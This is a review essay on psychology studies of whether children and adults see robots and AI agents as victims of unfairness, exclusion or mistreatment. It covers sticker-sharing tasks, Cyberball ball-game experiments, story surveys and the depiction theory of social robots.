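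Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that children may doubt that a robot wants stickers. The researchers chose stickers because children might think both a child and a robot could value them, whereas a robot obviously can't eat candy. But a child who thinks a robot has no use for stickers will expect little anger even from a robot with a full range of emotions, just as we would expect little from an adult who didn't get one. The child may also find the split less unfair, for the same reason some children gave against paying Robovie wages. So a growing doubt about whether robots want stickers could produce the whole pattern in Experiment 2, without any change in what children believe about robots' feelings.

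The youngest children's answers are hard to interpret for a different reason. These children may have expected the robot to be mad because they thought of it as something like a person, or they may have been ready to say the same about anything in the loser's place. Ayalon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which, because they didn't include an ordinary object, such as a toy car, for comparison.

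### When someone harms the robot

Studies of harm avoid the problem with stickers, because a robot that has no use for a prize might still mind being shoved. Some also include the missing comparison with ordinary objects. In *Children's perceptions of the moral worth of live agents, robots, and inanimate objects* (2019), Sommer and colleagues asked 126 Australian children aged 4 to 10 about harm to living things, robots and objects. According to a summary by Ayalon and colleagues, the harm was placing a box over each of them, and the children ranked robots between living things and objects. Older children found it more acceptable than younger children did to harm objects and animal-like robots, but both were about equally concerned for humanoid robots.

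The same study suggests that a being's moral standing can depend on the kind of treatment in question. The children thought physically harming a dog was as wrong as physically harming a child, but that giving away a child was worse than giving away a dog. Similarly, a robot could have a weaker claim to a prize than to being left unharmed, or the other way round.

Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, found that concern for a humanoid robot does decline with age. They told children about a boy who pushed another boy, a robot or a toy bear to the ground, or called them a mean name. In one experiment, 148 children aged 5 to 10 judged all three versions. They thought it was more acceptable to mistreat the robot than the boy, and more acceptable still to mistreat the bear. Older children made larger distinctions. The results may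 differ from those of Sommer and colleagues because pushing or insulting someone is a more obviously social offence than putting someone in a box.

In this experiment, children's ratings of a character's experience (whether it could feel hunger and fear) predicted their moral judgments better than their ratings of its agency did. But the analysis pooled the boy, the robot and the bear, so part of the link may be that children think boys both feel more and matter more than bears. The analysis doesn't establish that the children who objected most on the robot's behalf were the ones who thought it could feel.

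Other figures from the experiment suggest a looser connection. The robot's average was more than halfway from the boy's to the bear's on the questions about mental life as a whole, but only about a quarter of the way on whether the mistreatment was okay. The gap between boy and robot also grew more slowly with age in the moral judgments than in the ratings of experience (coefficients of 0.10 and 0.34), although the two scales may not be directly comparable. As in the first sticker experiment, older children seem to have revised their view of what the robot feels more than their view of how people should treat it. Shen's teenagers also fit this pattern, since they mentioned fairness more often than younger children did and emotions much less often.

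In an earlier experiment, Reinecke and colleagues asked 116 children aged 4 to 13 how much mistreatment had hurt Drew, who was a boy, a robot or a toy bear. On a scale from 0 to 3, the averages were 2.78 for the boy, 2.40 for the robot and 2.04 for the bear. The researchers found no difference between the three in whether children said yes or no to "hurt". Many children were apparently willing to say that a push or an insult hurts a toy bear, so we may learn little about robots in particular from the anger that 4- and 5-year-olds ascribed to Patricc. In a later experiment, younger children credited even a rock with a surprising amount of mental life, and some children gave it tokens that they could have spent on a prize. Reinecke and colleagues worried that children were play-acting, but they didn't rule out that the younger ones really thought robots could feel.

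A small study from China points the same way for children of about this age. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 5- and 6-year-olds whether to divert a vehicle from one group of characters towards another, and how appropriate their choice was. The characters in each scene were all people or all robots. The 38 children who had heard that the characters either protected or hurt others found saving well-behaved robots as appropriate as saving well-behaved people, but they rated saving a badly behaved robot as less appropriate than saving a badly behaved person. Among 36 other children, who had heard only that the characters kept or broke everyday rules such as waiting in line, it made no difference whether the characters were people or robots.

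Zeng and colleagues suggest that preschoolers apply everyday rules to both robots and people but grant only people a basic moral standing. If so, a young child might think that excluding a robot breaks a rule without thinking that the robot has moral standing. The evidence for this is weak, since the difference between the two groups of children was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). In both groups' scenes, a vehicle was about to hit someone, so even the scenes about everyday rules involved harm. The researchers also did not ask whether the children thought robots could suffer.

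Unlike the children, who were unsure what a robot feels, adults thought it felt very little. The 156 adults in the United States to whom Reinecke and colleagues gave the stories about Matt and Drew rated the robot's capacity for experience at 0.34 out of 3, compared with 0.29 for the toy bear and 2.63 for the boy. They also thought the mistreatment had hurt the robot no more than the bear (0.76 and 0.86). Yet they thought Matt should be in more trouble for mistreating the robot than for mistreating the bear. Their ratings of how much trouble he should be in were 0.37 points lower for the robot than for the boy, and 0.93 points lower for the bear than for the boy.

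Perceived suffering can't explain why adults were harder on Matt when his victim was the robot rather than the bear. A rule against pushing and name-calling doesn't explain it either, unless people think the rule applies more fully to robots than to toys. The adults credited the robot with much more agency than the bear (1.79 against 0.35), so they may have thought that something able to plan and communicate deserves decent treatment. Or they may have assumed that a robot costs more to repair. Calling a robot a mean name leaves nothing to repair, but the averages combine the insult with the push, so it is unclear whether the adults were also harder on Matt for the insult.

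## Ball games in which a robot or AI agent is left out

The adults in Reinecke and colleagues' study judged someone who harmed a robot. To study exclusion, researchers have put robots and AI agents into Cyberball and counted how often a participant throws the ball to a player that someone else ignores. Adults in these games tend to side with the robot, but their reasons are much less clear.

### Why people throw the ball to an ignored player

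Psychologists first used Cyberball to study how exclusion affects the person left out. Participants think they are playing online with two other people, but a computer controls both players, and after a couple of throws these players stop throwing them the ball. Participants then report need threat, a loss of the sense of belonging, self-esteem, control and meaningful existence. *Mobile Health Interventions*, a paper on health apps, describes an experiment by Zadro and colleagues in which excluded participants felt angry and reported need threat even when they knew that a computer controlled the other players and that a script fixed every throw.

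Watching someone else be excluded is unpleasant too. *Vicarious ostracism* covers nine experiments in which observers recognized the excluded person's distress and felt left out themselves. The reaction was stronger in observers who were close to that person or tried to take their perspective. Exclusion can affect onlookers even when the victim is a drawing. In one of the experiments, children watched an animation in which two shapes played ball and avoided a third, similar-looking shape. Afterwards, they acted friendlier than children who had seen the shapes avoid a butterfly.

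In another version, the participant is one of three players and can throw the ball to the player being excluded. In *Jumping on the 'bad'wagon?* (Lelieveld, Harris and van Dillen, 2020), 126 students played a game of 45 throws. In the exclusion games, one player threw only to the student, ignoring the third player. Students threw to the third player 61% of the time in these games, compared with 50% in a fair game.

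This made up only part of the shortfall. The ignored player threw equally often to the other two, and the excluder always threw to the student. A student who divides throws evenly therefore leaves the ignored player with about 22% of all catches. Throwing to it 61% of the time raises its share to about 26%, and reaching a third would take 80%. Few people could work this out mid-game, so the students may have been aiming for equal shares and missed. Or they may have wanted only to show that they weren't taking part in the exclusion.

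Other results from the same research suggest that people consider more than the victim when they decide where to throw. When the student and the excluder had the same colour on screen and the ignored player had a different one, the figure dropped to 53%, which was not reliably above half. In a later task, where participants could remove someone from a team, they said they chose partly because they generally disliked excluding anyone. Someone who feels this way might pass the ball to a robot without thinking about the robot's feelings.

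### Sympathy for an AI agent, but no blame for the excluder

In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 244 participants each played a ball game with another human and a virtual agent they knew was an AI. The other human threw to the agent a fair number of times in some games and only to the participant in others. Participants who saw the human exclude the agent threw to it more often and felt more sympathy for it, but they did not think worse of the human.

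The extra throws fit all four readings of "unfair". A participant could throw to the agent to even out the counts, to follow the rule that everyone gets a turn, to give the agent what it was owed, or to cheer it up. The throws also take almost no effort, so they can't show how much participants cared about the agent's treatment.

The absence of blame is more informative, because the human did something wrong on every reading except the imbalance reading. Participants who believed the human had wronged the agent should have thought less of that person, unless they saw an excuse, such as the human not realizing that an AI agent could mind being left out. But it would be odd for participants to believe that an agent could mind and assume that the other player had no idea. A simpler explanation is that most participants didn't think the human had wronged the agent.

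Younger participants were less likely to make up for the agent's exclusion, and no other characteristic the researchers examined affected this. Brogan reports in *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* that participants were between 18 and 62 and that the older ones were more likely to perceive unfairness. Younger people may therefore have thrown less to the agent because they didn't see its exclusion as unfair, rather than because they saw the unfairness and didn't care.

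Zhou and colleagues' experiment had no human victim, so they relied on earlier research to compare responses to agents and humans. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in a later paper, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, that people compensated the agent less than participants in earlier studies had compensated humans. If the agent's treatment triggered the same social rule, the rule influenced people less.

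### The media equation

Zhou and colleagues explain their 2024 results by distinguishing mindless from mindful responses. On their account, participants applied the rule of including everyone without considering whether it made sense for an AI. When participants thought about the agent more carefully, they did not see it as comparable to a human, so they did not hold its exclusion against the other player.

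The idea comes from the media equation, a theory that Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass developed in the 1990s. It holds that people respond to computers and other media much as they respond to other people. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* explains that a few cues are enough to prompt this response, such as using language, responding to the user or filling a role that people usually fill. These cues draw attention to what the machine has in common with a person and away from the fact that it has no feelings. Early experiments found that people were polite to computers, returned their favours and applied gender stereotypes to them. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* reports that these people were fully aware they were using a computer.

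In the ball game, the agent catches the ball, throws it back and waits for its next turn, as a human player would. That is enough to make the participant apply the rule about including everyone and throw to the agent before considering whether it has feelings. If this is right, throwing to the agent is no more evidence of a belief about it than thanking a cash machine is evidence of a belief about the machine.

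The account explains why people would help the agent without blaming the human, but it doesn't easily explain their sympathy. The researchers surveyed participants after the game, so participants had as much time to reflect on their sympathy as on their opinion of the human. If reflection removed the blame, it should have weakened the sympathy too. Perhaps beliefs affect feelings less than they affect judgments of people, as when someone feels sorry for a character in a film.

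People can also follow a rule deliberately without believing that breaking it would hurt anyone. A participant might think that the point of a three-player game is for three players to play it. That participant would make the same throws as someone who responds mindlessly or thinks the agent has feelings. Researchers could help distinguish mindless throws from deliberate ones by varying how long people have to choose, or by reminding half of them before each throw that the agent is a program. More time and reminders should make mindless throws less common, but not deliberate ones.

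The age difference also has more than one possible explanation. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the research programme that grew out of Nass's work) argues that the original participants responded socially because a computer that behaved socially was new to them. If so, the habit should fade as people get used to such machines, and it may already have faded more in younger adults. But Brogan reports that Zhou's team thinks familiarity could lead people to treat agents as team members more automatically. The two explanations predict different behaviour from people who use AI agents every day, whatever their age.

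When people have to explain an exclusion, they do distinguish between humans and machines. In *Who ignores you matters*, Arlinghaus, Mambilla and Maier (2026) studied the reverse case, in which a human or a robot leaves the participant out. Participants took exclusion by a human personally, for example as a sign of dislike, but attributed exclusion by a robot to mechanics or programming. Zadro's participants felt left out even though they knew that their opponents were following a script. So people's feelings during a game don't always show what they believe is happening.

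### Presenting the robot as a machine

If people include a robot because they think it has a mind, they should include it more after seeing evidence of one. *Social inclusion of robots depends on the way a robot is presented* (Roselli, Ciardo and Wykowska, 2022) tested this with iCub, a humanoid robot. The study recruited 160 people online, about half of them with a background in engineering or computer science, and analysed data from 147. Participants believed they were playing a ball game with iCub and another person. The other person threw to iCub twice and then never again. Each time participants received the ball, they had half a second to choose where to throw it.

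After 100 choices, participants watched a 40-second video and then played again. Half of them saw iCub perform an action with a goal. The others saw its installation on a platform and its calibration. Roselli and colleagues expected the goal-directed video to make people include the robot more, but the results went the other way. These are the percentages of throws that went to iCub:

| Participants | Before the machine video | After the machine video | Before the goal-directed video | After the goal-directed video |
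|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 51.5 | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.7 |
| Technology background | 53.0 | 59.3 | 52.9 | 57.7 |
| All | 52.2 | 58.0 | 51.8 | 55.7 |

The increase was statistically significant after the machine video but not quite after the goal-directed one (p = 0.06). Roselli and colleagues suggest that people expect robots to be machines and are more willing to interact with one that meets this expectation. They also suggest that participants may have seen iCub as more autonomous after the machine video, but this is hard to reconcile with footage of its installation.

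After the videos, the two groups differed by 2.3 percentage points, or about two throws in 100. Individual participants varied much more, with standard deviations of 15 to 18 points, so two groups of about 73 people could easily differ this much by chance. The difference was significant in the researchers' statistical model, but it is weak evidence that presenting a robot as a machine makes people kinder to it.

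The results are more useful as evidence against the original prediction. Given the size and spread of the two groups, the goal-directed video is unlikely to have increased inclusion by more than about three points, so any effect of seeing the robot pursue goals was probably small in this game. Inclusion could still depend on whether people think the robot has a mind, because the researchers didn't ask participants what they thought iCub could do or feel, and a short clip may not have changed anyone's opinion. The clip also showed functional agency at most, and people can believe that a robot pursues goals without believing that it minds being ignored.

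Participants may not even have been making up for the exclusion. Nobody played a fair game for comparison, and before the videos participants threw to iCub only 52% of the time, well below the 61% that Lelieveld's students gave an ignored human. They may have thrown to iCub more after the videos because they had watched the other player ignore it for longer, or because seeing it on video had made them interested in it. The low starting figure also fits poorly with the mindless account. With half a second to choose, people should rely heavily on automatic rules, yet they barely favoured the robot.

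In *A Study on Social Inclusion of Humanoid Robots*, Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) had participants play the game in person with a physical iCub robot and a person who had been told to exclude it. Between two games, participants learned about the robot's mechanics and software. They threw the ball to the robot to make up for the exclusion equally often before and after the lesson. Similarly, in the online experiment, people with a technology background threw to iCub about as often as everyone else.

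This is close to asking whether people would still call the treatment unfair after learning that the robot feels nothing. But participants could learn about iCub's motors and software without changing their minds about its inner life, just as a person can know a great deal about neurons and still believe that people feel. Even so, anyone who had been throwing to the robot because they vaguely assumed it felt left out had a reason to think again, and the number of throws didn't fall. The lesson also drew attention to the facts that social cues supposedly push out of mind, so a defender of the mindless account would have to say that the cues take over again once the game starts. Or participants may have had another reason to include the robot, one that the lesson didn't affect, such as not wanting to look inconsiderate in front of another person.

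### What a rating of the robot's feelings measures

In the first of three experiments by Marinucci and colleagues, 140 people watched humans either include a robot in a game of Cyberball or exclude it. Those who saw the exclusion attributed more negative emotion to the robot and a greater threat to its needs. They also felt worse themselves, thought worse of the humans and saw the players as less of a group. In the second experiment, 172 people responded about the same way to an excluded human as to an excluded robot. The third, with 238 people, used exclusion on social media instead of a ball game, and it made no difference how humanlike the robot was.

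Taken literally, these ratings mean that adults think exclusion upsets a robot about as much as it upsets a person. That would make them the best evidence from any of the games that people who call a robot's treatment unfair believe it can suffer. But this is hard to reconcile with the low ratings adults give when researchers ask directly about a robot's capacity to feel. Reinecke and colleagues' participants rated it 0.34 out of 3, and Ladak and colleagues' participants gave even a robot puppy 17 out of 100.

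The conflict may come from the kind of question asked. Asking how a robot felt presupposes that it felt something, as did the question about how mad Patricc would be. Suppose an onlooker is sure that the robot has no feelings, and a questionnaire asks her, "How sad did the robot feel?", on a scale from 1 to 7. Her literal answer is 1. But she may assume that the researcher wants to know how a player feels when left out, and answer 5. If the robot had received its share of throws, she would have answered 2.

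Comparing an excluded robot with an included one doesn't show whether people believe the robot can be hurt. An onlooker who is rating the situation rather than the player would rate the two robots differently even if she believed that neither feels anything. She would also give the same rating to a human in the robot's place, and the robot's face wouldn't affect her rating. Marinucci and colleagues found this pattern in their second and third experiments. If people were reporting literal beliefs, we would expect them to rate the human higher than the robot, and probably a humanlike robot higher than a machine-like one.

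The experiment with a human victim may also have missed a real difference. Even if its 172 participants had formed just two groups of 86, it would have been likely to detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. But it would very likely have detected a gap as large as the one between people's usual ratings of human and robot experience.

As a control, researchers could ask participants, "Was the robot able to feel anything during the game?" and let them answer yes, no or not sure. Half would answer before the emotion ratings and half after, in case the question itself changes the ratings. If people who say no still rate the excluded robot as much sadder than the included one, the scale isn't measuring what they believe. If they give both robots the lowest rating, and the difference comes entirely from people who say yes, the literal interpretation becomes much more plausible.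 Researchers could also put an automatic ball launcher in the third position and ask how sad it felt. Its rating might also be above zero, since adults in Reinecke and colleagues' study gave even a toy bear a rating above zero for how much mistreatment had hurt it.

The onlookers' reports of their own feelings don't have this problem, because nobody doubts that they can feel. We can be fairly confident that watching people exclude a robot made them uncomfortable. Some may have read their own discomfort into the robot, which would raise its ratings even if they had no considered belief about its mind.

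### How exclusion changes the way people see a human victim

A person can think that someone is upset without changing their view of how much that person is able to feel. Park and Park (2015), in *Observing Social Exclusion Leads to Dehumanizing the Victim*, measured how much observers thought players were able to feel. They showed 218 South Korean students a game of 30 throws between three women. In one version, each woman received a third of the throws, and in the other, one woman received only two. The students then rated the players on scales from 1 to 7.

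The students thought the victim was about as capable of pain, fear and hunger when she was excluded (4.02) as when she played in the fair game (4.03). But exclusion lowered her ratings on human nature, a set of traits such as curiosity and impulsiveness that psychologists use to distinguish people from machines. Her average fell from 3.93 to 3.22 on the positive traits and from 3.62 to 2.65 on the negative ones. Park and Park interpret this as a subtle form of dehumanization that helps onlookers make sense of the exclusion and excuse themselves for doing nothing.

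A less troubling explanation is that someone who rarely gets the ball has little chance to seem active, fun-loving or impulsive. The students also rated the victim less extraverted, as we would expect if they were just describing what they had seen. They thought her more agreeable than the same player in the fair game, so they hadn't turned against her.

If people react to robots in the same way, leaving a robot out of a game shouldn't make them think it more capable of feeling, and might make it seem more like a machine. Physical harm may have a different effect, since some studies find that people attribute more pain to a robot after someone harms it. The finding about human victims also suggests that exclusion may lower the human's rating as well as raise the robot's, which could be another reason why the two get similar ratings.

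### Does the excluder look bad?

Students in Park and Park's study rated a woman who had excluded another player as less warm (2.32, compared with 3.54 in the fair game) and less moral (3.19, compared with 3.88). Marinucci and colleagues found that people also judge humans more harshly for excluding a robot, but Zhou and colleagues found no such effect when the excluded player was an AI agent.

The size of Zhou's experiment doesn't explain the difference. If its 244 participants were divided evenly between the exclusion and fair games, it had a good chance of detecting a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations. In Park and Park's data, the excluder's warmth rating dropped by more than one standard deviation and her morality rating by about 0.6. So Zhou's participants may have blamed the human slightly, but probably not as much as Park and Park's students did.

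The participants' role in the game may matter more. Marinucci's participants only watched, while Zhou's played and the excluder threw them every ball. They may not have wanted to think badly of someone who kept choosing them, particularly a fellow human who was ignoring a machine. Even a shared colour with the excluder was enough to make Lelieveld's students less willing to help an ignored player. Zhou's participants could also remedy the exclusion themselves, so they may have held less against the human.

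But this can't be the whole explanation. According to Brogan, earlier studies with human victims found that people who threw extra balls to the victim also tended to dislike the excluder. If so, being able to help doesn't normally stop people from blaming the excluder, and it must also have mattered that the victim was an AI agent. A single experiment could settle this by having some people play and others watch, with a human, a robot or an AI agent as the victim.

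When onlookers do blame the excluder, they may be judging that person's character rather than objecting on the robot's behalf. They may think that someone who shuts a robot out of a game for no reason would do the same to a new colleague. That judgment fits the norm reading and doesn't require the robot to be a moral patient. Marinucci's results for blame are therefore compatible with either the norm reading or the suffering reading, and researchers can't use the ratings of the robot's emotions to decide between them until someone asks the control question.

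### People treat agents less well than humans overall

A 2025 meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues gives context for the ball games. It combines the results of 146 studies that compared how people respond to an artificial partner and to a human partner who performs equally well. The researchers express each difference in standard deviations so that they can compare different measures.

People were less generous towards agents than towards humans, for example sharing less money with them (−0.65). At that size, the average person treats an agent less generously than about three in four people treat a human. People also showed less moral engagement with agents, which includes guilt and moral acts (−0.38), and ascribed less agency to them (−0.71). But in practice they trusted agents about as much as humans (−0.02), and they adapted to both about as readily (0.00). This supports the media equation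 for cooperation but not for moral concern. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people give agents similar instrumental value to humans but less intrinsic value.

The meta-analysis can't show whether people are less generous to agents because they think agents feel less. None of the 23 kinds of response it covers is a judgment about whether the partner can feel. It also covers only interactions between two parties, so it leaves out games in which a third player is ignored. None of its studies used the generative AI systems that people now talk to every day.

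Some differences depended on the setting. People liked agents less than humans when the two looked different (−0.54), but not reliably less when they looked the same (−0.06). People ascribed much less agency to agents than to humans face to face (−1.25), but the gap was much smaller and not statistically significant through a computer (−0.37). In the usual version of Cyberball, the players are simple figures on a screen who all do the same thing with the ball. These conditions may be close to the most favorable for treating a machine like a human player, and people may be less inclined to do so when they can see a robot next to a human.

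## How people describe unfairness to robots in their own words

In the ball games, researchers decided how people would mistreat the robot and which scales onlookers would use to judge it. In Banks's survey, 442 US adults, selected to resemble the population in sex, race, age and political views, instead made up their own short stories about humans treating a robot well or badly. When the topic was unfairness, they wrote most often about people excluding the robot.

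### Stories about a robot called Ray

Each participant first watched a video of one of three robots. One had a human face and body, one looked like a six-legged spider, and the third was a one-eyed machine that stayed in place. All three gave the same introduction in the same voice, calling themselves Ray and saying they went out into the world and looked for special and interesting things. Participants then wrote three stories of three to five sentences, each about one of six moral topics such as care, fairness or loyalty. The study randomly assigned the topics and whether the human in the story behaved well or badly, so about 110 people wrote about unfairness.

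Banks sorted the unfair acts into three themes and counted every mention, so one story could add several to the total:

| Theme | Mentions | What people do to Ray |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 108 | Ignore it, keep it out of groups or public places, or insult it until it can't take part |
| Compromise | 76 | Damage it, take its belongings or its place in line, or refuse it help it could expect |
| Delete | 44 | Treat it as a non-person without a will of its own, or block its opportunities |

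The first theme accounts for 47% of these mentions. Some mentions in that theme are insults rather than exclusions, but Banks put other exclusions under "delete", such as a boss refusing to hire Ray because it is a machine. Exclusion is therefore very likely the most common kind of unfairness in the stories, though its exact share is unclear.

Banks's instructions may have encouraged this. They described unfair treatment as acting unjustly towards Ray, denying it the same opportunities as others, or cheating it out of a right or benefit. Participants who started from the second phrase would write about exclusion, and those who started from the third would write about theft or queue-jumping. The description did not mention feelings, so participants who wrote about emotional harm added it themselves. However, some may have written a story about care or harm immediately beforehand, and the instructions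 for that story did mention Ray's emotional well-being.

### Which readings the stories fit

In stories of a few sentences, people rarely explain why the treatment is unfair, but some details fit one reading better than the others. When someone takes Ray's place in line, the obvious complaint is that people shouldn't cut in line, which fits the norm reading. In one story about fair treatment, a person thinks it is all right to cut in front of Ray because Ray isn't real, and a bystander defends Ray. The bystander may be defending the rule against cutting, or may think the place belonged to Ray.

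Another participant imagined a sign that bars AI from a public place. People who obey the sign are following a rule, so anyone who calls the ban unfair must be objecting to the rule itself. They could appeal to a more general rule that public places should be open to everyone, but then they are already counting robots as part of "everyone". This is closer to the standing reading.

In one story, Ray, a robot, arrives at a deli in a party of four, and the hostess asks whether they mean three. The slight is that she doesn't count Ray as a guest, though she hasn't refused it a seat. A person in Ray's position might well feel hurt, but the story makes just as much sense if Ray feels nothing.

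In other stories, a human interferes with what Ray is doing. In one, Ray starts charging at a free power outlet, and a man tells it to "beat it" and plugs in his phone. Ray has functional agency in these stories, and its claim to fair treatment seems to rest on that. One participant thought it would be unfair to violate Ray's warranty. Banks compares this to violating a person's right to healthcare, but a warranty normally protects the buyer, so this could also be a case of indirect concern.

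Some participants mentioned emotional harm, which fits the idea that they believed the robot could suffer. Banks doesn't count these mentions separately but includes them in the 76 for "compromise", a theme that also covers physical damage, theft, refused help and undeserved punishment. Emotional harm was therefore probably much less common than exclusion. Participants could still have assumed that exclusion would upset Ray but not said so.

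None of the examples Banks gives is purely about unequal numbers, but the task gave participants little chance to describe unfairness as only an imbalance. It asked them to describe a human treating Ray unfairly, so someone had to be at fault.

The stories about fair treatment help explain what participants thought Ray was missing. Just over half of the mentions in those stories' three themes (84 of 166) were about treating Ray like a human, such as inviting it along or showing it the respect one would show any stranger. Banks concludes that people see a robot as a moral patient largely to the extent that they are willing to blur the line between humans and machines.

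Participants were imagining these situations, however, so their stories are good evidence that people can easily conceive of a robot as the victim of exclusion, but not of how many believe a real one could be. Banks also left out answers that rejected the premise, so the counts don't show how many people thought it absurd to speak of unfairness to a robot. Participants had little experience with social robots, rating their familiarity at 1.95 out of 7, and many were probably adapting what they knew about the mistreatment of people.

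### Sadness without belief

For *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 people one of three videos of robots being mistreated and collected their comments. Each video lasted about 35 seconds. In one, a person breaks the legs of a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kick and push a two-legged robot until it falls over. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a robot made by Unitree.

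Some viewers of the spider video felt sad even though they denied that the robot could feel. One wrote that it was "not real and has no feelings" but that the video was still a bit sad "for some reason". Another felt bad for the robot "irrationally", as if someone were torturing a spider or crab for fun. These viewers noticed that their emotions didn't match their beliefs, but others may not notice or may not say so, which is a reason for caution about the sympathy and discomfort people reported after the ball games.

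Other viewers were more concerned with the abusers. One thought that a person who wants to treat a robot badly probably wants to treat people badly too. Another said it was wrong to enjoy harming something that can't harm you back. Both comments fit the norm reading. If the two viewers learned that people who kick robots are no more dangerous than anyone else, the first should stop objecting, but the second could still object to the enjoyment.

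A third group objected only to the waste of property. A few viewers of the Unitree video wanted robots to have "dignity and respect", as the standing reading would suggest. One commenter rejected all these views by comparing the robot to a toaster. The comments show the range of opinion, but Yang and colleagues don't say how many people held each view.

The survey ratings are less informative than the comments. Viewers were angrier about the abuse of the two-legged robot (4.19) and the Unitree robot (4.12) than about the abuse of the spider (3.04). Yang and colleagues treat anger as a sign that people perceive an injustice towards the robot, but viewers disgusted by the abusers' character would also report anger. The researchers attribute the difference in anger to how humanlike the robots were, but the people in the videos also did different things to each robot. The article also describes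 the Unitree robot as humanoid in one place and as four-legged and animal-like in another.

### An insulted robot and an insulted computer

Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues (2017) ran a better-controlled comparison in *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners*. Small groups of participants imagined they were shipwrecked and chose five items to take on a lifeboat. Either a small humanoid robot or a laptop displaying a similar face recorded their choices. A hidden operator made the machine get two of the five answers wrong and apologize. The person reading out the answers, who was secretly working with the researchers, either responded neutrally or insulted the machine, for example by calling it stupid.

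Carlson and colleagues analysed answers from 80 people, 20 in each version. When they defined mistreatment as behaviour meant to damage, insult or belittle another, participants thought the insulted robot had been mistreated more than the insulted computer. They also felt more sympathy for the robot, though only mildly. Before giving the definition, the researchers had asked a yes-or-no question about mistreatment, and the difference in answers narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058). The definition depends on the speaker's intent, so a participant could accept that the robot was mistreated without thinking it minded.

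Participants also rated how much they agreed that the robot had as much emotion as a human. They rated the insulted robot slightly above the middle of the scale, and higher than a robot that behaved the same way but received a neutral response. This fits the theory of dyadic morality, which links deliberate wrongs to victims who can feel. Park and Park found no such increase for an excluded woman.

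Another possible explanation for the higher rating is that participants were describing a convincing performance. Whenever the robot apologized, it hid its face in its arm as if wiping away tears. This could look like a programmed flourish after a neutral response, but after an insult it looks like crying. The computer had no arms, so the gesture could also explain some of the extra sympathy for the robot. Participants also took part in groups of three or four, so the 20 people in each version came from only about six groups. If one member laughed at the insults or looked shocked, the others may have followed.

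### This robot and robots in general

People may also describe a particular robot in terms they would reject for robots in general. In another experiment, participants saw a photo of a robot or human interviewer and read transcripts of a health interview in which the interviewer was polite or impolite. They summarized the interview in their own words and marked adjectives as true or false of the interviewer. Later, they answered a survey about whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings.

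Participants used a lot of human language for the robot in their summaries and choice of adjectives, but attributed very little inner life to robots in the survey. Someone could apparently describe the robot as if it had an attitude and, a few minutes later, deny that robots have attitudes. If people use "unfair" and "hurt" in the same way, their casual remarks about an excluded robot will exaggerate how much inner life they believe it has.

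However, the survey answers aren't necessarily people's real beliefs. Participants who had read about a robot interviewer tended to give robots more human qualities in the survey than those who had read about a human one. Reading about one robot seems to have changed their general view a little, or at least made human descriptions come to mind more easily. Someone can also consistently think that robots in general have no feelings but that this one might.

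### Robots as puppets

Clark and Fischer (2023) argue in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a character, much as they treat a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. They argue that this is how people can talk about a robot's feelings one moment and its battery the next.

On this account, people can think of a robot such as Honda's humanoid Asimo in three ways. The base is the machine itself, made of metal, plastic and sensors. The prop is the same object seen as a representation, just as a piece of felt can represent a frog. The character is the humanlike being called Asimo that the prop represents. People pretend to interact with the character while keeping the machine in mind, and they can quickly switch between the two. Clark and Fischer describe a Danish woman who answered a serving robot's "Cheers" in English and then talked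 to her friends in Danish in front of it, which would have been rude if the robot had been a person.

If this is right, "Robovie's feelings were hurt" can be true of the character and false of the machine, just as Hamlet kills Polonius although no actor dies. The name "Robovie" refers to both, so a child who hears "Does Robovie have feelings?" has to guess which one the interviewer means. Clark and Fischer think this explains why 60% of the children said that Robovie has feelings while 89% said that a person can sell it. At least 49% gave both answers, presumably thinking of the character in the first question and the machine in the second. But the two answers don't conflict, since people sell puppies and still believe that puppies have feelings.

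The theory is more helpful in explaining how people can call a robot's treatment unfair without believing it was hurt. Clark and Fischer point out that a depicted character can do real things. When Asimo kicks a ball, for example, the ball really moves. Likewise, the robot in the game of catch really receives only 2 of the 30 throws. A spectator can therefore mean the complaint about the throws literally and the remark about hurt feelings only as part of the pretence. That spectator would agree that the robot was hurt in the way a theatregoer would agree that Hamlet is sad, but would still call the game unfair after the pretence was over.

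Make-believe explains less about why people condemn the abusers. Clark and Fischer discuss an experiment in which people watched a man punch and choke Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot, and felt pity for it and anger at him. They suggest that the viewers were angry at the man as a character in the scene, not at the actor. But some of Yang and colleagues' viewers worried about how the actual people in the videos would treat others, and audiences don't usually worry that an actor who plays a murderer will kill someone. A defender of the theory could reply that the actor follows a script, whereas someone who chooses to torment a puppet for fun may reveal something about themselves.

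### Objections to the depiction theory

In a response published with Clark and Fischer's article, Blatter and Weber-Guskar object that emotions about fiction rarely lead to action. A frightened film viewer tenses up but doesn't flee the cinema. Clark and Fischer had suggested that someone who saw a forklift injure a man would call an ambulance, but would take her time contacting the owner if it hit the robot Asimo. Blatter and Weber-Guskar point out that this is a guess, and that people have refused to hit robots or switch them off. Some soldiers have even risked their lives to save one.

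In their reply, *On depicting social agents* (2023), Clark and Fischer say that emotions about fiction are real and sometimes lead to action. Clark, for example, shouts warnings at characters in crime films. But shouting at a television carries no risk, so the example doesn't explain why anyone would take a serious risk for a character. The soldiers may have had practical reasons, since a bomb-disposal robot can save their lives. Blatter and Weber-Guskar also suggest that the theory could be kept if people separate the character from the machine in thought but not in feeling. That would fit the viewers who called their sadness irrational.

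Bigman, Surdel and Ferguson think the theory is unnecessary. People differ in how much mind they attribute to one another, and they change these judgments during a conversation. The same processes could explain why people treat a robot as a person at one moment and as a machine the next. Bigman and his colleagues concede that their approach doesn't easily explain why people sometimes seem to suspend disbelief on purpose.

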